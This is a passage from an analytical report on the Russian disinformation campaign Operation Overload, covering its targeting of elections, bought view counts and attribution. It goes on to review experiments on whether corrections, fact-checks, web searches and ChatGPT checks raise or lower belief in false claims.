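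*Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation, covers about 300 accounts on X, Bluesky and TikTok in the second quarter of that year. X had removed 73% of the sampled posts, up from 20% in the previous quarter, and the other two platforms had removed more than 90%. ISD found no substantial organic engagement with the posts that remained. Bluesky posts averaged less than one like each, and some TikTok videos had more likes than views, which suggests purchased engagement.

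This is good evidence that the campaign was struggling, but ISD could judge engagement only on posts that were still online. If moderators tend to remove the posts that more people see and report, the remaining posts will look less successful than the campaign as a whole. The three million TikTok views that WIRED reported might therefore include a real audience, or they might come mostly from bots.

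### The elections of 2026

Germany held several state and municipal elections in September 2026. *An old dog with no new tricks* (Maristany de las Casas, 2026), a later ISD investigation, counted 269 posts about them on X, published on 21 days between 24 June and 1 September. *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (Meyer, 2026), written for the Berlin research centre CeMAS, documented 141 different videos from nearly the same period, with false claims about 53 politicians. Within three weeks, one account accused a candidate from the left-wing party Die Linke of four unrelated offences. Germany's domestic intelligence agency linked the videos to Matryoshka, according to The Insider, and warned that the campaign was trying to set East and West Germans against each other.

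The posts seem aimed more at journalists than at voters in Saxony-Anhalt. Only seven of the 269 were in German, and most of the others were in English, even though 20 of the 31 media outlets they imitated were German. A typical post had one sentence of text, a video and a string of tagged news organisations. One post tagged sixteen.

The campaign was also careless. Some posts misspelled candidates' names or assigned them to the wrong party. A Spanish post called the liberal FDP the "SvDP", the abbreviation of the party's full name in Russian. The operators reused a doctored clip of an actor, changing its message from opposition to weapons for Ukraine to a call to divide Germany. They posted only on weekdays, mostly between three and seven in the afternoon, German time. DW also noticed quiet weekends in the posts it reviewed.

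The fake celebrity videos described earlier were part of a larger effort in the United States. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes a 16 October Bloomberg report that found scores of other clips making false allegations against Democratic candidates. By early September, ISD had also seen the network begin targeting France's 2027 presidential election.

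The operators also follow what officials say about them. On 20 April 2026 two American senators announced that they had asked Meta and Google to do more against Russian interference in Armenia's coming election. According to The Insider's *Kremlin bot network Matryoshka answers U.S. senators' appeal to Meta and Google*, the network responded with a new series of fake videos.

Meyer notes that in 2026 German media covered the election campaign extensively after Antibot4Navalny gave them its data, so at least some of the coverage began with researchers rather than with an e-mail asking for a check. Journalists who write about the operation as a whole can leave out most of the individual fakes, but they still tend to describe a few. Maristany de las Casas, for instance, reproduces all four accusations against the Die Linke candidate and labels them as false.

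Maristany de las Casas believes the campaign first tried to overwhelm newsrooms and now also seeks headlines that exaggerate its influence. If so, an article warning that Russian fakes are flooding an election could help the campaign without repeating any specific lie.

### Buying an audience

A newsroom deciding whether to debunk a fake usually looks at its view count, and the operators evidently know this. Bloomberg reported that they were using "an army of bots" to inflate the counts on their midterm videos. Maristany de las Casas gives an example of this from a German election post, which had nine views just after publication and 114,600 a few minutes later. ISD also tracked the likes on one post and found that all arrived in a single burst within the first hour.

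An editor can spot other signs in a minute by opening the account. One post had 110,200 views and 405 likes but no comments, and the account behind it had two followers. This check will stop working if the operators start buying comments, which are also for sale.

*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), from a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, reports the price of fake engagement. In the autumn of 2025, researchers created 126 non-political posts on seven platforms and spent €252 on fake engagement for them. They received 27,653 views, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 17,553 comments from about 30,000 fake accounts. That is roughly €2.50 per thousand units of engagement, averaged across all four types.

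In a separate test, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues ran advertisements from fake accounts and got 206,234 views and 200 likes for €130, or about €0.63 per thousand views. Some of those viewers may have been real people, because platforms show advertisements to ordinary users. The researchers still judged advertising the more expensive and demanding method overall, and accounts ready to run advertisements cost more than ordinary fake ones.

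The two figures give only a rough sense of what bot views on X cost, since neither is a price for them. At these rates, 200,000 views would cost about €130 to €510. The imaginary campaign in the previous section bought 1.24 million views for $1,240. Those views would cost roughly €780 to €3,150, so the assumed price was reasonable.

The operators appear to hire their bots on the commercial market. Atanasova and colleagues refer to hired amplification networks on X, and the DFRLab found that the accounts reposting one fake about American election fraud also routinely shared cryptocurrency promotions. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues report that most of what commercial bots amplify is still of this kind. A large bot following is therefore weak evidence that a state has invested heavily in a story, because somebody may simply have ordered the reposts.

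X has become better at removing bought engagement. After four weeks, 43% of the engagement the researchers had bought there was still in place, down from 62% in the previous test, and after five weeks 82% of the fake accounts were gone. This does little to help an editor who has to decide within hours whether to publish a debunk, because the bots deliver engagement within minutes and the debunk is already out by the time X removes them.

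### How many people saw the fakes

Few estimates of organic reach exist, and their methods differ considerably. The most recent concerns the American midterm videos. This report has it only secondhand, from The Stochastic Parrot's *Russia's Bots Manufactured the Number* (2026), a machine-written comparison of press coverage. According to that comparison, Antibot4Navalny saw posts jump to 200,000 views in the first hour and then level off, while the magazine Mother Jones estimated that only a few thousand real users had seen such a post.

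| Fake | Views shown | Evidence on real viewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graffiti sent to 162 accounts on X, April 2024 | 720 after eight days | VIGINUM took the low figure as a sign that audience was a secondary aim |
| Videos from 13 TikTok accounts, spring 2025 | 3 million | No estimate; ISD suspected bots behind most TikTok engagement |
| Post about the German elections, summer 2026 | 114,600 within minutes | The speed of the jump points to bots |
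| Posts about the US midterms, autumn 2026 | 200,000 in the first hour | A few thousand, according to Mother Jones |

If Mother Jones is right, the counter overstated the real audience by a factor of perhaps fifty. In the earlier break-even example, a gap of about that size was enough to change whether a debunk removed believers or added them. On those assumptions, an editor who trusted the counter would publish the debunk and increase the number of believers.

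Researchers who looked at the German videos came to a similar conclusion about reach. Julia Smirnova of CeMAS called their reach "mostly inauthentic", the European Broadcasting Union reports. Maristany de las Casas found that the posts seemed to reach few people directly unless media or other actors amplified them. This supports the central worry about debunks, since coverage is then one of the few ways these fakes can find a real audience. But ISD measured only the posts, not how many people the coverage reached, so the size of the effect is unknown.

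### Fact-checkers who stopped answering

The campaign seems to have become less effective at wasting fact-checkers' time. SEE Check attributes the improvement in Southeast Europe partly to early warnings between organisations. Vesna Radojević, of the Serbian outlet Raskrikavanje, described e-mails in English, full of words like "scandal" and "shock", as "a pretty stereotypical bot job". The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) said that its targeted members had mostly spotted the fake tips and that the campaign had not misled them.

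A professional body has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is credible. Many members identified the e-mails early and handed them to CheckFirst, which is how the investigation got its data. This way of collecting data could also make fact-checkers as a group look more alert than they were, since an organisation that thought the e-mails were genuine had no reason to forward them.

A fact-checker who knows that a video comes from a Russian campaign may debunk it for that very reason, but the debunk will still introduce the video to new readers, which is what the sender wants. EFCSN's statement therefore doesn't conflict with the finding about the 250 articles, because the statement concerns deception and the finding concerns publicity.

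SEE Check's interviewees saw two remaining risks. Jordi Ilić of Faktograf worried about ordinary newsrooms, which may not realise that someone is manipulating them. Radojević pointed out that staff who have received months of harmless links might one day click on one that installs spyware. Filtering out the messages saves time and also deals with the spyware risk.

### Who runs it, and what they count as success

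There is fairly strong evidence that the operators are in Russia. Atanasova and colleagues obtained data showing that someone logged in to one of the e-mail accounts from a residential Russian internet address in August 2024, while the account was sending messages. They also traced the QR codes in some fakes to a person connected with Otri, a Russian marketing agency. One e-mail to CORRECTIV was partly in Russian.

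It is less clear which organisation is behind Operation Overload. The main candidate is the Social Design Agency, a Russian company that runs influence campaigns for the presidential administration with a firm called Struktura. Meyer reports that Clemson University and the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency both consider a link likely, because the operation's tactics and distribution networks overlap with the company's other work. Both companies have been publicly accused of running Doppelgänger, a campaign that cloned the websites of Western newspapers. The Social Design Agency's leaked internal documents could in principle show how operators measure their results.

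A Telegram channel that distributes Overload's fakes appears in a leaked presentation by an organisation called "Centre S". Leaked papers from the Social Design Agency mention Centre S in connection with disinformation work for the presidential administration. VIGINUM adds that Doppelgänger had earlier circulated very similar fake news videos, including one from March 2023 with the logo of Le Figaro.

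Each step in the attribution leaves room for doubt. Two unconnected customers could easily use the same channel, because channels of this sort sell space. VIGINUM found an intermediary for one of them who openly offered to publish content for money. Anyone can also copy a video format. In June 2024 VIGINUM said that no technical evidence tied the operation to whoever had designed the fakes. Recorded Future (2024), a security company, said only that Overload "likely shares" organisational or operational similarities with campaigns such as Doppelgänger. In September 2026, ISD was still urging German intelligence services to begin a formal attribution.

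An internal report listing Western debunks among the month's achievements would be much better evidence that the operators count them as a success than a polite reply to CORRECTIV is. But a report from the Social Design Agency would be evidence about Overload only if the agency runs Overload, or if the two report to the same client in the same way. Meyer and VIGINUM's evidence for a link between the agency and Overload doesn't cover how Overload's staff measure their work.

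The operators keep office hours and take public holidays, so they probably have an employer, and an employer or client will want to see results. Maristany de las Casas warns that exposing the operation may demonstrate its "continued relevance to those funding it". Press cuttings or a post with 200,000 views would help show that relevance. Some of the bought views could be meant to impress the client as much as to fool editors. This is speculation, but it would explain why the operators keep posting English videos about German state elections even though hardly any voters see them.

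### Intent, reach and belief

The investigations show that the senders want newsrooms to look at their fakes, since they tagged a hundred fact-checkers by hand, at a rate of one every 45 seconds. It is less certain whether their main aim is to gain publicity, waste newsrooms' time, damage reputations or produce a good report for their client, and that aim may have changed since 2023.

These studies counted posts, e-mails, articles, views and removals, but none measured whether people believed the claims. In an interview with the investigative outlet VSquare about Russian campaigns more generally, an analyst said that the finding of limited effect rested on engagement figures from the platforms. The interviewer fairly objected that a lack of evidence for impact doesn't mean the impact is small. Low engagement is good evidence that few people saw a post on the platform, but engagement figures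 omit people who heard the story from a friend or read about it in a newspaper.

Outsiders are also finding such claims harder to test. DiResta (2026), in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, examined the claim that Ukrainian strikes on the Russian technology company Yandex had silenced Russian bots. The evidence didn't show that they had, and researchers' shrinking access to platform data made the claim hard to check. Estimates of how many real people see Overload's posts depend on the same kind of data.

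The evidence on the effect of debunks lacks data about the readers of those 250 articles. Investigators would need to know how many had already seen the fake, what the others believed after reading, and whether they still remembered the verdict a month later.

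## Experiments on readers of corrections

Psychologists study corrections by showing them to people and then measuring what those people believe. Much of this work looks for a backfire effect, a term that covers two possible problems. People may reject a correction that threatens their politics and hold the false claim more firmly. A correction may also make the claim familiar by repeating it, so that people who forget the verdict later think the claim is true. An editor might try to prevent the first problem by finding a messenger the reader trusts, and the second by not repeating the claim.

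### Corrections that threaten a reader's politics

Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published the best-known evidence for political backfire in 2010. They gave students mock news articles, some of which included a correction. Conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion were more likely to believe it had them than conservatives who read no correction.

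Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested for the backfire effect on 52 issues with more than 10,000 participants, and reported in 2019 that no correction reliably triggered it. In *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (2022), Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues list seven other papers that failed to find or replicate political backfire, including one led by Nyhan. They add that, to their knowledge, all the positive results have come from subgroups of participants, and that the subgroups differ from study to study. This is a reason to doubt those results, because a researcher who divides a sample by party, ideology and strength of feeling will probably find some group whose belief in the false claim rose by chance.

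Some studies still find that corrections backfire. *Disputed tags on election misinformation can backfire among Trump supporters* (Dolan, 2024) describes a study of the "disputed" tags that Twitter put on claims of fraud in the 2020 election. This is another subgroup result, though Trump's supporters are the group one would have picked in advance for that claim.

Political backfire is probably a minor problem for planted fakes, because a reader who has never heard of the mosquito salon has no belief in it to defend. A reader who already dislikes Ukrainian refugees might still prefer the fake to the correction. Nyhan and Reifler later advised journalists to quote experts who speak out against a misperception common on their own side.

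### Corrections that make a claim familiar

The evidence for familiarity backfire began with a 2007 manuscript in which Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz described giving people a flyer of "myths" and "facts" about the flu vaccine and testing them half an hour later. According to *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020), readers misremembered many of the myths as facts and viewed the vaccine less favourably than people who had never seen the flyer. The manuscript never appeared in a journal, but it became the most commonly cited evidence for the effect, and several guides to debunking advised communicators not to repeat a myth.

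In an earlier experiment, from 2005, Skurnik and colleagues showed participants some claims marked as false once and others marked as false several times. Three days later, older adults, but not younger ones, were more likely to misremember the repeatedly corrected claims as true. The experiment had no group that never saw the claims, so it couldn't show whether the corrections had done more harm than saying nothing.

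Later tests mostly found that corrections did not backfire. In 2013 Cameron and colleagues compared the same flyer with other formats, measuring people's knowledge before reading and a week later. Every format reduced misconceptions. The myths-and-facts format did best, and the one that left out the myths did worst. Swire and colleagues found no backfire, even among elderly people and after delays of up to three weeks. In *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023), Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson failed to reproduce a familiarity backfire that Pluviano and colleagues had reported in 2017.

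Repeating the myth may help because it shows readers which belief they need to change. Ecker and colleagues think that people update their memory more easily when they have the claim and the correction in mind at the same time.

Familiarity still weakens corrections, even if it doesn't reverse them. A post on the blog Shaping Tomorrow's World describes a pattern in Swire's data. When researchers told people that a true claim was true, belief in it rose and stayed up for weeks, but corrections of false claims wore off faster. We would expect this if people remember a claim for longer than the verdict on it, since familiarity would then make the claim more believable whether or not it was true.

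### Meeting a claim for the first time in its correction

Most of those experiments used claims that participants might already have heard, but readers may first learn of a planted fake from a debunk. The first encounter adds the most familiarity, so any backfire effect should be easiest to find in such cases.

In *Correcting the unknown*, Autry and Duarte (2021) had undergraduates read passages of several paragraphs, some of which mentioned, for example, a blue car. Later in the passage, students read that the car was not blue, that it was red, or nothing about its colour. They then answered open questions, and the researchers counted mentions of blue. Reading "not blue" reduced the mentions among students who had already read about a blue car, but among those who hadn't, it increased them compared with no correction. Maciuszek and Polczyk (2017), in *There was not, they did not*, had reported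 a similar effect with a spoken description of a house. Telling listeners that an object was not there could lead them to remember that it was.

Autry and Duarte's result came from a single passage. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (Prike, Blackley and colleagues, 2023) reports that the increase was no longer statistically significant in a second experiment with six passages.

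Ecker and colleagues ran three larger experiments with 1,718 American adults in total. From 48 obscure claims they chose six true and six false ones that almost nobody had heard. One of the true claims was that Scotland's national animal is the unicorn. Some participants saw only a fact-check, which repeated the claim and marked it "TRUE" or "FALSE" without an explanation. Others saw only the claim, or the claim followed by the fact-check. A control group saw neither. A week later, participants answered indirect questions that tested whether they were relying on the claim, and then rated the claim itself, both on scales from 0 to 10.

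In the first experiment, with 371 people, the corrections backfired slightly. The group that had seen only corrections scored 5.40 on the indirect questions about false claims, compared with 5.06 for the control group, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. Direct ratings of the false claims were nearly identical, at 4.39 and 4.38.

The second experiment had 939 participants and repeated the test with more people in each group. It also tested some participants minutes after reading. These are its average scores for the false claims, with the control group's single result repeated in both columns:

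| What participants had seen | Indirect score, same day | Indirect score, a week later | Direct rating, same day | Direct rating, a week later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 5.01 | 5.01 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Claim only | 5.22 | 5.51 | 3.88 | 5.06 |
| Correction only | 3.65 | 4.99 | 2.37 | 3.99 |
| Claim, then correction | 3.49 | 4.98 | 1.92 | 3.82 |

The backfire disappeared, along with most of the benefit. Right after reading a correction, people were much less inclined to rely on the false claim than the control group was. A week later, their indirect score had returned to the control group's level.

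In the third experiment, some of the 408 participants did a memory task to distract them while they read. The distracted group scored 5.08 after a week, against 5.11 for the control group. The group with only a trivial task scored 4.74, so the correction still helped them. That benefit was about as large as the harm in the first experiment. Pooling all three experiments, Ecker and colleagues found the indirect scores about nine times more likely if corrections had no effect than if they had one.

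These experiments may make corrections look more effective than they are. The control group took one test in a single session, while the other participants had to come back after a week, and between 16% and 32% of them did not. The researchers also recruited the control group separately instead of assigning people to it at random. If the people who returned were more careful than average, they may also have remembered more corrections.

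Prike and colleagues avoided this problem by having every participant read several news reports, each in a different condition. In one report, a football club had dropped its star player, and some versions said that this "was not due to a failed drug test". In their first experiment, with 276 people, they used open questions like Autry and Duarte's and found no significant increase in references to the drug test or the other false causes. In the second, with 604 people, reading only a correction reduced reliance on the false claim by about half a standard deviation on an immediate test (d = 0.48), but the effect was close to zero after a week (d = 0.04).

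Prike and colleagues' third experiment, with another 276 people, did produce a backfire on one measure. They picked two corrections that readers tended to doubt, including a city spokesperson's denial that the cost of a stadium had caused a budget deficit. In open-ended answers, participants who had read these denials mentioned the false cause more often than those who had not. One reasoned that since officials denied it, "it is probably due to the sports arena". The rating scales showed no backfire (d = 0.06). For corrections that readers had little reason to doubt, the ratings showed a clear benefit (d = 0.47).

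Operation Overload's fakes sometimes invite this kind of denial from the accused. When a video accuses a France 24 journalist of commissioning graffiti, a rebuttal from France 24 may look self-serving to someone who has never heard the accusation. A fact-check by an outlet with no stake would probably be safer.

The results of newer experiments also disagree. Thomas and Autry (2024), in *Unlicensed Corrections Violate the Gricean Maxims of Communication*, used text messages about the meanings of invented words. People who received a correction with no context used the false meaning more than people who received no information. They attribute this to the ordinary rules of conversation. People rarely deny something nobody has suggested, so an unexpected "it does not mean X" hints that somebody had a reason to think it did.

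A normal debunk supplies the missing context by explaining that a fake video is circulating. The finding applies more to bare denials, such as a one-line official statement or a reply copied out of its thread.

In the largest of these tests of first encounters, Nibat, Trendel and colleagues (*Familiarity backfire effects?*, 2026) showed 1,400 people news stories about companies, including false ones that had circulated in real life. Some participants saw the false stories labeled "false". The stories then appeared again, all without labels, mixed with new ones. False stories first seen with the label received an average accuracy score of 1.77, compared with 2.10 for false stories seen for the first time and 2.31 for those seen before without a label.

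Seeing the label with the story the first time served as a warning, and left people less inclined to believe the story than if they had never seen it before. A "disputed" label was weaker, only cancelling the effect of repetition. Nibat and colleagues repeated the study with 994 people and a three-day gap, and again found no backfire.

Autry is an author of both papers that report a backfire on first encounter, and Ecker is an author of many that report none. Nibat's team includes neither of them, which gives its result some extra weight. The evidence suggests that a clear correction from a credible source doesn't make a new claim more believable, though a terse or suspicious denial may.

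### Why the comparison group decides the answer

Depending on the comparison, the table above can show that corrections of unfamiliar claims help, do nothing or do harm. A week after reading only a correction, people scored 4.99 on the indirect questions. The correction helped compared with seeing the bare claim (5.51), but did nothing compared with seeing neither (5.01, the control group). Its effect had worn off over the week, since people tested minutes after reading it scored only 3.65. Without the control group's score, that rise could look as if the correction had backfired.

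Nibat and colleagues list fifteen earlier studies of familiarity backfire, of which six reported the effect, two had mixed results and seven did not find it. Some of the six, including Skurnik's 2005 experiment, are weaker evidence because they had no group without a correction and counted myths that people misremembered as facts.

An editor should choose the comparison that matches what would happen without the debunk. If readers will soon see the fake anyway, they resemble the people who saw the claim without a correction, and a correction leaves them better off. If they would never have seen it, they resemble the control group.

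Even the control group is an imperfect stand-in for people who never hear of a fake. Its members rated the false claims at about 4.4 out of 10 on average, but only because a researcher had asked them about claims they had never considered. Outside the laboratory, someone who has never heard of the mosquito salon has no opinion about it and can't mention it to a friend. A correction that leaves its readers at 4.1 has done no harm by the experiment's standard, but some of those readers may now hold a false belief they would otherwise never have formed.

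Open questions are closer to ordinary life because participants have to bring up the claim themselves. But a student who has never read the word "blue" in connection with a car has little reason to write it, so the control group scores almost zero and the correction can only raise the score. Counting mentions can also confuse memory with belief. Prike and colleagues gave no points to answers that mentioned the false cause in order to reject it, and under that rule the backfire appeared only for the doubtful denials.

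### Unreliable questions and apparent backfire

Someone with no firm view may rate a claim 3 today and 5 three weeks later for no particular reason. If that person read a correction in between, a researcher comparing the two ratings will record a backfire.

Swire-Thompson and colleagues measured how often corrections backfire. In two experiments with 920 people, participants rated 21 false claims and rated them again three weeks later. After the first rating, about half read a correction of each claim with two or three sentences of explanation, and the rest read none. No claim backfired more among people who had read the correction than among people who had not. Claims that the uncorrected group rated less consistently seemed to backfire more, with a correlation between reliability and backfire rate of −0.61 in one experiment and −0.73 in the other.

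An earlier review of 72 measures from 31 studies, by some of the same researchers, had found similar evidence. Half of the measures relied on a single question, but these accounted for 81% of the reported backfires, including every familiarity backfire. A single question is usually less reliable than an average of several, because one odd answer counts for more.

Inconsistent answers explain many of the apparent backfires in studies that compare people's ratings before and after a correction. They explain less when researchers assign people to groups at random, because the inconsistency should then affect every group equally. In randomized studies, noise mainly makes chance results more likely in both directions, which may be what happened in the first and third of Ecker's experiments. Ecker and colleagues suspect that ratings of unfamiliar claims are especially unreliable because people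 have no existing knowledge to base them on. If so, measurement is worst for the claims that matter most here, and studies could miss a small real backfire.

### Effects on other beliefs

A correction can also change how people judge other claims. In 2020, Pennycook and colleagues reported an "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some false headlines made the unlabelled ones seem more accurate. Readers apparently took the missing label as a sign that somebody had checked the headline. Marking some true headlines as verified removed the effect.

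Readers can also become too suspicious. In 2024 Hoes and colleagues published experiments from the United States, Poland and Hong Kong on fact-checks and other common measures against misinformation. The measures generally reduced belief in false statements, but they also reduced belief in true ones. This could easily do more harm than good, because most news is true. For example, if someone reads 95 true stories and five false ones, and corrections lower belief in each false story by ten percentage points and in each true story by one, the reader loses on average 0.5 false beliefs and 0.95 true ones.

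Nibat and colleagues looked for both problems in their brand experiments and found neither. True stories seemed no more or less accurate when the false stories around them were labelled. But they didn't test whether unlabelled false stories seem more accurate alongside labelled ones, which is the more worrying form of implied truth. Stories about companies may also provoke less suspicion than stories about politics.

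Their results on the companies are more troubling for anyone deciding whether to debunk a fake. Participants believed stories labelled "false" less, but still thought worse of the company. People who had seen no stories rated well-known brands at 5.45. Those who had seen a false story twice rated the brand in it at 3.87 if the story had no label and 3.88 if it was labelled the second time. For unknown brands, the label undid only about a fifth of the damage.

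Some of this gap may be a short-lived reaction to having just read something unpleasant. If the gap lasts, counting only the people who believe the claim understates the harm from exposure to it. A reader of Ukrinform's debunk could accept that no refugee ever opened a mosquito salon and still come away with a slightly worse opinion of Ukrainian refugees, which was presumably the campaign's aim. Ecker and colleagues raise a related point about framing. An official who denies any "plans for a carbon tax" may convince people that no tax is coming but still lead them to think of climate policy as a tax.

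### What the meta-analyses add

Meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, differ widely on how well corrections work. Chan, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Debunking*, found large effects, with d between 1.14 and 1.33. But the false information had an even larger effect in those experiments (2.41 to 3.08), and much of that effect remained after the correction. The corrections had room for a large effect because the researchers had just created a strong false belief.

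The main recent meta-analysis, by Chan and Albarracín, covers misinformation about science and found that debunking did not reliably work. Across 75 studies and 245 effect sizes, the average effect was d = 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.26. *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) reports these figures but rejects the conclusion.

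Chan and Albarracín (2025) replied that they had combined several types of research on corrections, including studies of debunking and of the continued influence of false claims. Debunking studies usually compare a correction with no correction, while continued-influence studies often compare corrected people with people who never saw the claim. An average across both kinds can be close to zero even if corrections work well. The research-methods blog Data Colada also criticised the overall average, but acknowledged that Chan and Albarracín mainly wanted to explain why effects vary and had calculated a separate average for corrections alone. The figure of 0.11 is therefore a poor guide to b1, the share of earlier viewers who stop believing a claim.

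Another meta-analysis, summarised in the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* (2026), supports warning people early. The meta-analysis covers 60 effects from 24 publications on misinformation made with generative AI, with 33,801 participants. Corrections that people received before the false claim reduced its perceived accuracy by a small to moderate amount and were the most consistent remedy. The effects of labels varied widely.

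### Values for b1 and b0

None of these papers reports b1 or b0 directly, because they give average ratings instead of the share of people who believe a claim. A rating can be treated as a probability, so that a difference of one point on a ten-point scale counts as 0.1, but this conversion is crude because many people choose 5 when they don't know.

On that basis, b1 in the first two of Ecker's experiments comes to between 0.17 and 0.20 on the day of the correction, and between 0.03 and 0.12 a week later. The value of 0.25 in the earlier break-even example therefore looks high, at least for a bare "false" tag. A correction with a good explanation should reduce belief more. The labels that Martel and Rand tested cut belief in false headlines by nearly 28%, so b1 would be about 0.08 if 30% of viewers had initially believed the headline.

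The estimate of b0, the share of new readers who come away believing the claim, depends on the comparison group. Compared with people who had never seen the claim, Ecker's pooled results give a range from about −0.03, a small benefit, to 0.02 once sampling error is included. The first experiment alone gives 0.03, so the earlier value of 0.02 is near the top of the range.

If the new readers would otherwise never have seen the fake, b0 should instead be the whole share who believe it after reading the debunk. The best hint comes from Prike's open questions, which people answered about a minute after reading. The great majority of those who had seen only a correction never cited the false cause, so b0 was probably small at that point. Prike and colleagues used rating scales for the test a week later, so it isn't clear how many people would have brought up the claim by then.

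A cautious editor might allow for a b0 between 0 and 0.1 for a plausible fake, though the upper figure is a guess. If b1 is 0.05, the break-even q is 29% when b0 is 0.02 and 67% when b0 is 0.1.

### Who reads a debunk outside the laboratory

In an experiment, the researcher decides who sees the correction. Ecker and colleagues recruited people who had each completed at least 5,000 paid online tasks, with an approval rate of 97% or more, and displayed each fact-check for at least three seconds. They attributed the fact-checks to an invented organisation, "Facts First", which they introduced as independent. Outside experiments, a fact-check has to attract its own readers, and some of them will already distrust the outlet.

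Experiments also control whether readers see a correction before or after the false claim. Democratic Erosion's *Correcting U.S. Election Misinformation* (2024) points out that this order is easy to determine in a survey but rarely so in the real world. The same fact-check can serve as a warning to readers who haven't seen the claim and a correction for those who have. *Recalling fake news during real news corrections can impair or enhance memory* notes that when a fact-check comes late, people have to notice for themselves that a later report contradicts what they read.

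Most of these studies also lack an audience. According to *New Frontiers in Fighting Misinformation* (2025), research on corrections has focused on changing one person's mind, although on social media many others see the false post, the correction and the argument that follows.

The most important group missing from these experiments may be people who never open the article. Someone scrolling through a feed may read only the headline, and the headline of The Insider's article on the fake celebrity videos contains the slur without the evidence against it.

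## Experiments on people who check claims with search engines and chatbots

In the experiments on corrections, the researchers gave participants the verdict. People who check a claim themselves have to find one, and what they read while checking can make them more or less likely to believe the claim.

### Looking up a false story

Media-literacy guides often advise people to search the web when they doubt a story. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested this advice in five studies with American participants between late 2019 and late 2021, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. They took the most popular new articles from mainstream and low-quality news sites and asked participants whether each was true. Six professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and their most common rating served as the correct answer.

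Searching raised belief in false articles in all five studies. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often participants rated an article as true:

| Study | Comparison | Age of articles | False articles | True articles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Searchers and non-searchers | Up to 48 hours | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | Same people before and after searching | Up to 48 hours | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
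| 3 | Same people before and after searching | Three to six months | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 (COVID-19 only) | Same people before and after searching | Up to 72 hours | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5 | Searchers and non-searchers | Up to 72 hours | +10.7 | +15 |

In the second study, 17.6% of the people who had correctly rated a false article as false changed their answer to "true" after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated one as true changed their answer to "false".

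Studies 2 to 4 had no group that rated the articles twice without searching, so seeing the article a second time may explain part of the increase. Studies 1 and 5 avoid this problem by comparing separate groups. But the result in study 1 was fairly weak and disappeared when participants rated the articles on a seven-point scale. The agreement among the five studies is more convincing than any one of them.

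Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles. In studies 1 and 5, it raised belief in true articles more than belief in false ones, so it didn't make people worse at telling them apart. This is somewhat reassuring for people who look up ordinary news, but it doesn't help someone who looks up a planted fake.

*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports the opposite effect. In that study, 104 people watched false videos about the pandemic and then searched the internet. After the search, their average rating of the videos' credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The effect of a search probably depends on the results, which Aslett and colleagues examined in their fifth study.

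### How a fake's own words lead to a data void

Participants in that study installed a browser extension that recorded their top ten Google results. When they looked up a false article, 38% saw at least one link to an unreliable news site, compared with 15% when they looked up a true one. Belief in false articles rose among people who got at least one unreliable link in ten, but didn't change among people whose results all came from highly reliable sites.

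So even good search results didn't reduce belief. Reliable sites may not have covered the false claim. Aslett and colleagues also caution that they didn't assign people to good or bad results. People with weaker digital skills saw more unreliable sites, and they may have been easier to mislead anyway.

Search terms made a large difference to how often people found unreliable sites. About 9% of searches consisted of the article's exact headline or web address. When people searched for a false article this way, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Excluding the original article from the results lowers these figures to 57% and 18%, so copying the headline often led people to other pages that repeated the story.

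One article claimed that lockdowns and vaccine mandates were pushing the United States into an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included "engineered famine", 63% returned an unreliable site, compared with none of those that used "famine" without "engineered". Reliable outlets had no reason to use that phrase. A data void can therefore exist for a phrase even when the wider topic has plenty of good reporting.

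Low-quality sites copy each other's stories, so a reader may find several pages that seem to confirm a claim independently. Operation Overload deliberately creates the same impression.

These studies ended in 2021, and Aslett and colleagues note that changes to search engines could alter the effect. Chatbots can have the same problem if a user pastes in a false claim and the chatbot searches for its wording.

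### ChatGPT's headline checks in 2023

An early chatbot experiment showed that a vague answer can do harm. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) gave 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw a ChatGPT 3.5 fact-check under each headline, some could choose whether to open it, and a control group saw only the headlines.

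ChatGPT correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse on the true headlines, labelling three correctly and four as false, and was unsure about the other thirteen. The model had no web search, so its accuracy is weak evidence about current systems, but people's reactions to its answers are still informative.

DeVerna and colleagues found that ChatGPT's fact checks did not significantly change how well people told true headlines from false ones overall. When ChatGPT wrongly labeled a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by 12.8 percentage points. When it gave an uncertain verdict on a false headline, belief rose by 9.1 points. Belief did not change significantly when ChatGPT correctly labeled a headline false.

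The finding about unsure answers rests on only two headlines, but it is plausible. ChatGPT often hedged by writing that something was "possible" but that it had no information about it. A reader already inclined to believe the headline could easily take that as encouragement.

Checks written by people improved participants' ability to tell true from false headlines by 18 points, almost entirely by raising belief in the true ones. But the researchers tested these checks a year later, and each one opened with a clear verdict and a comment on the publisher's reliability, so the comparison doesn't show whether the human authorship or the clearer format made the difference.

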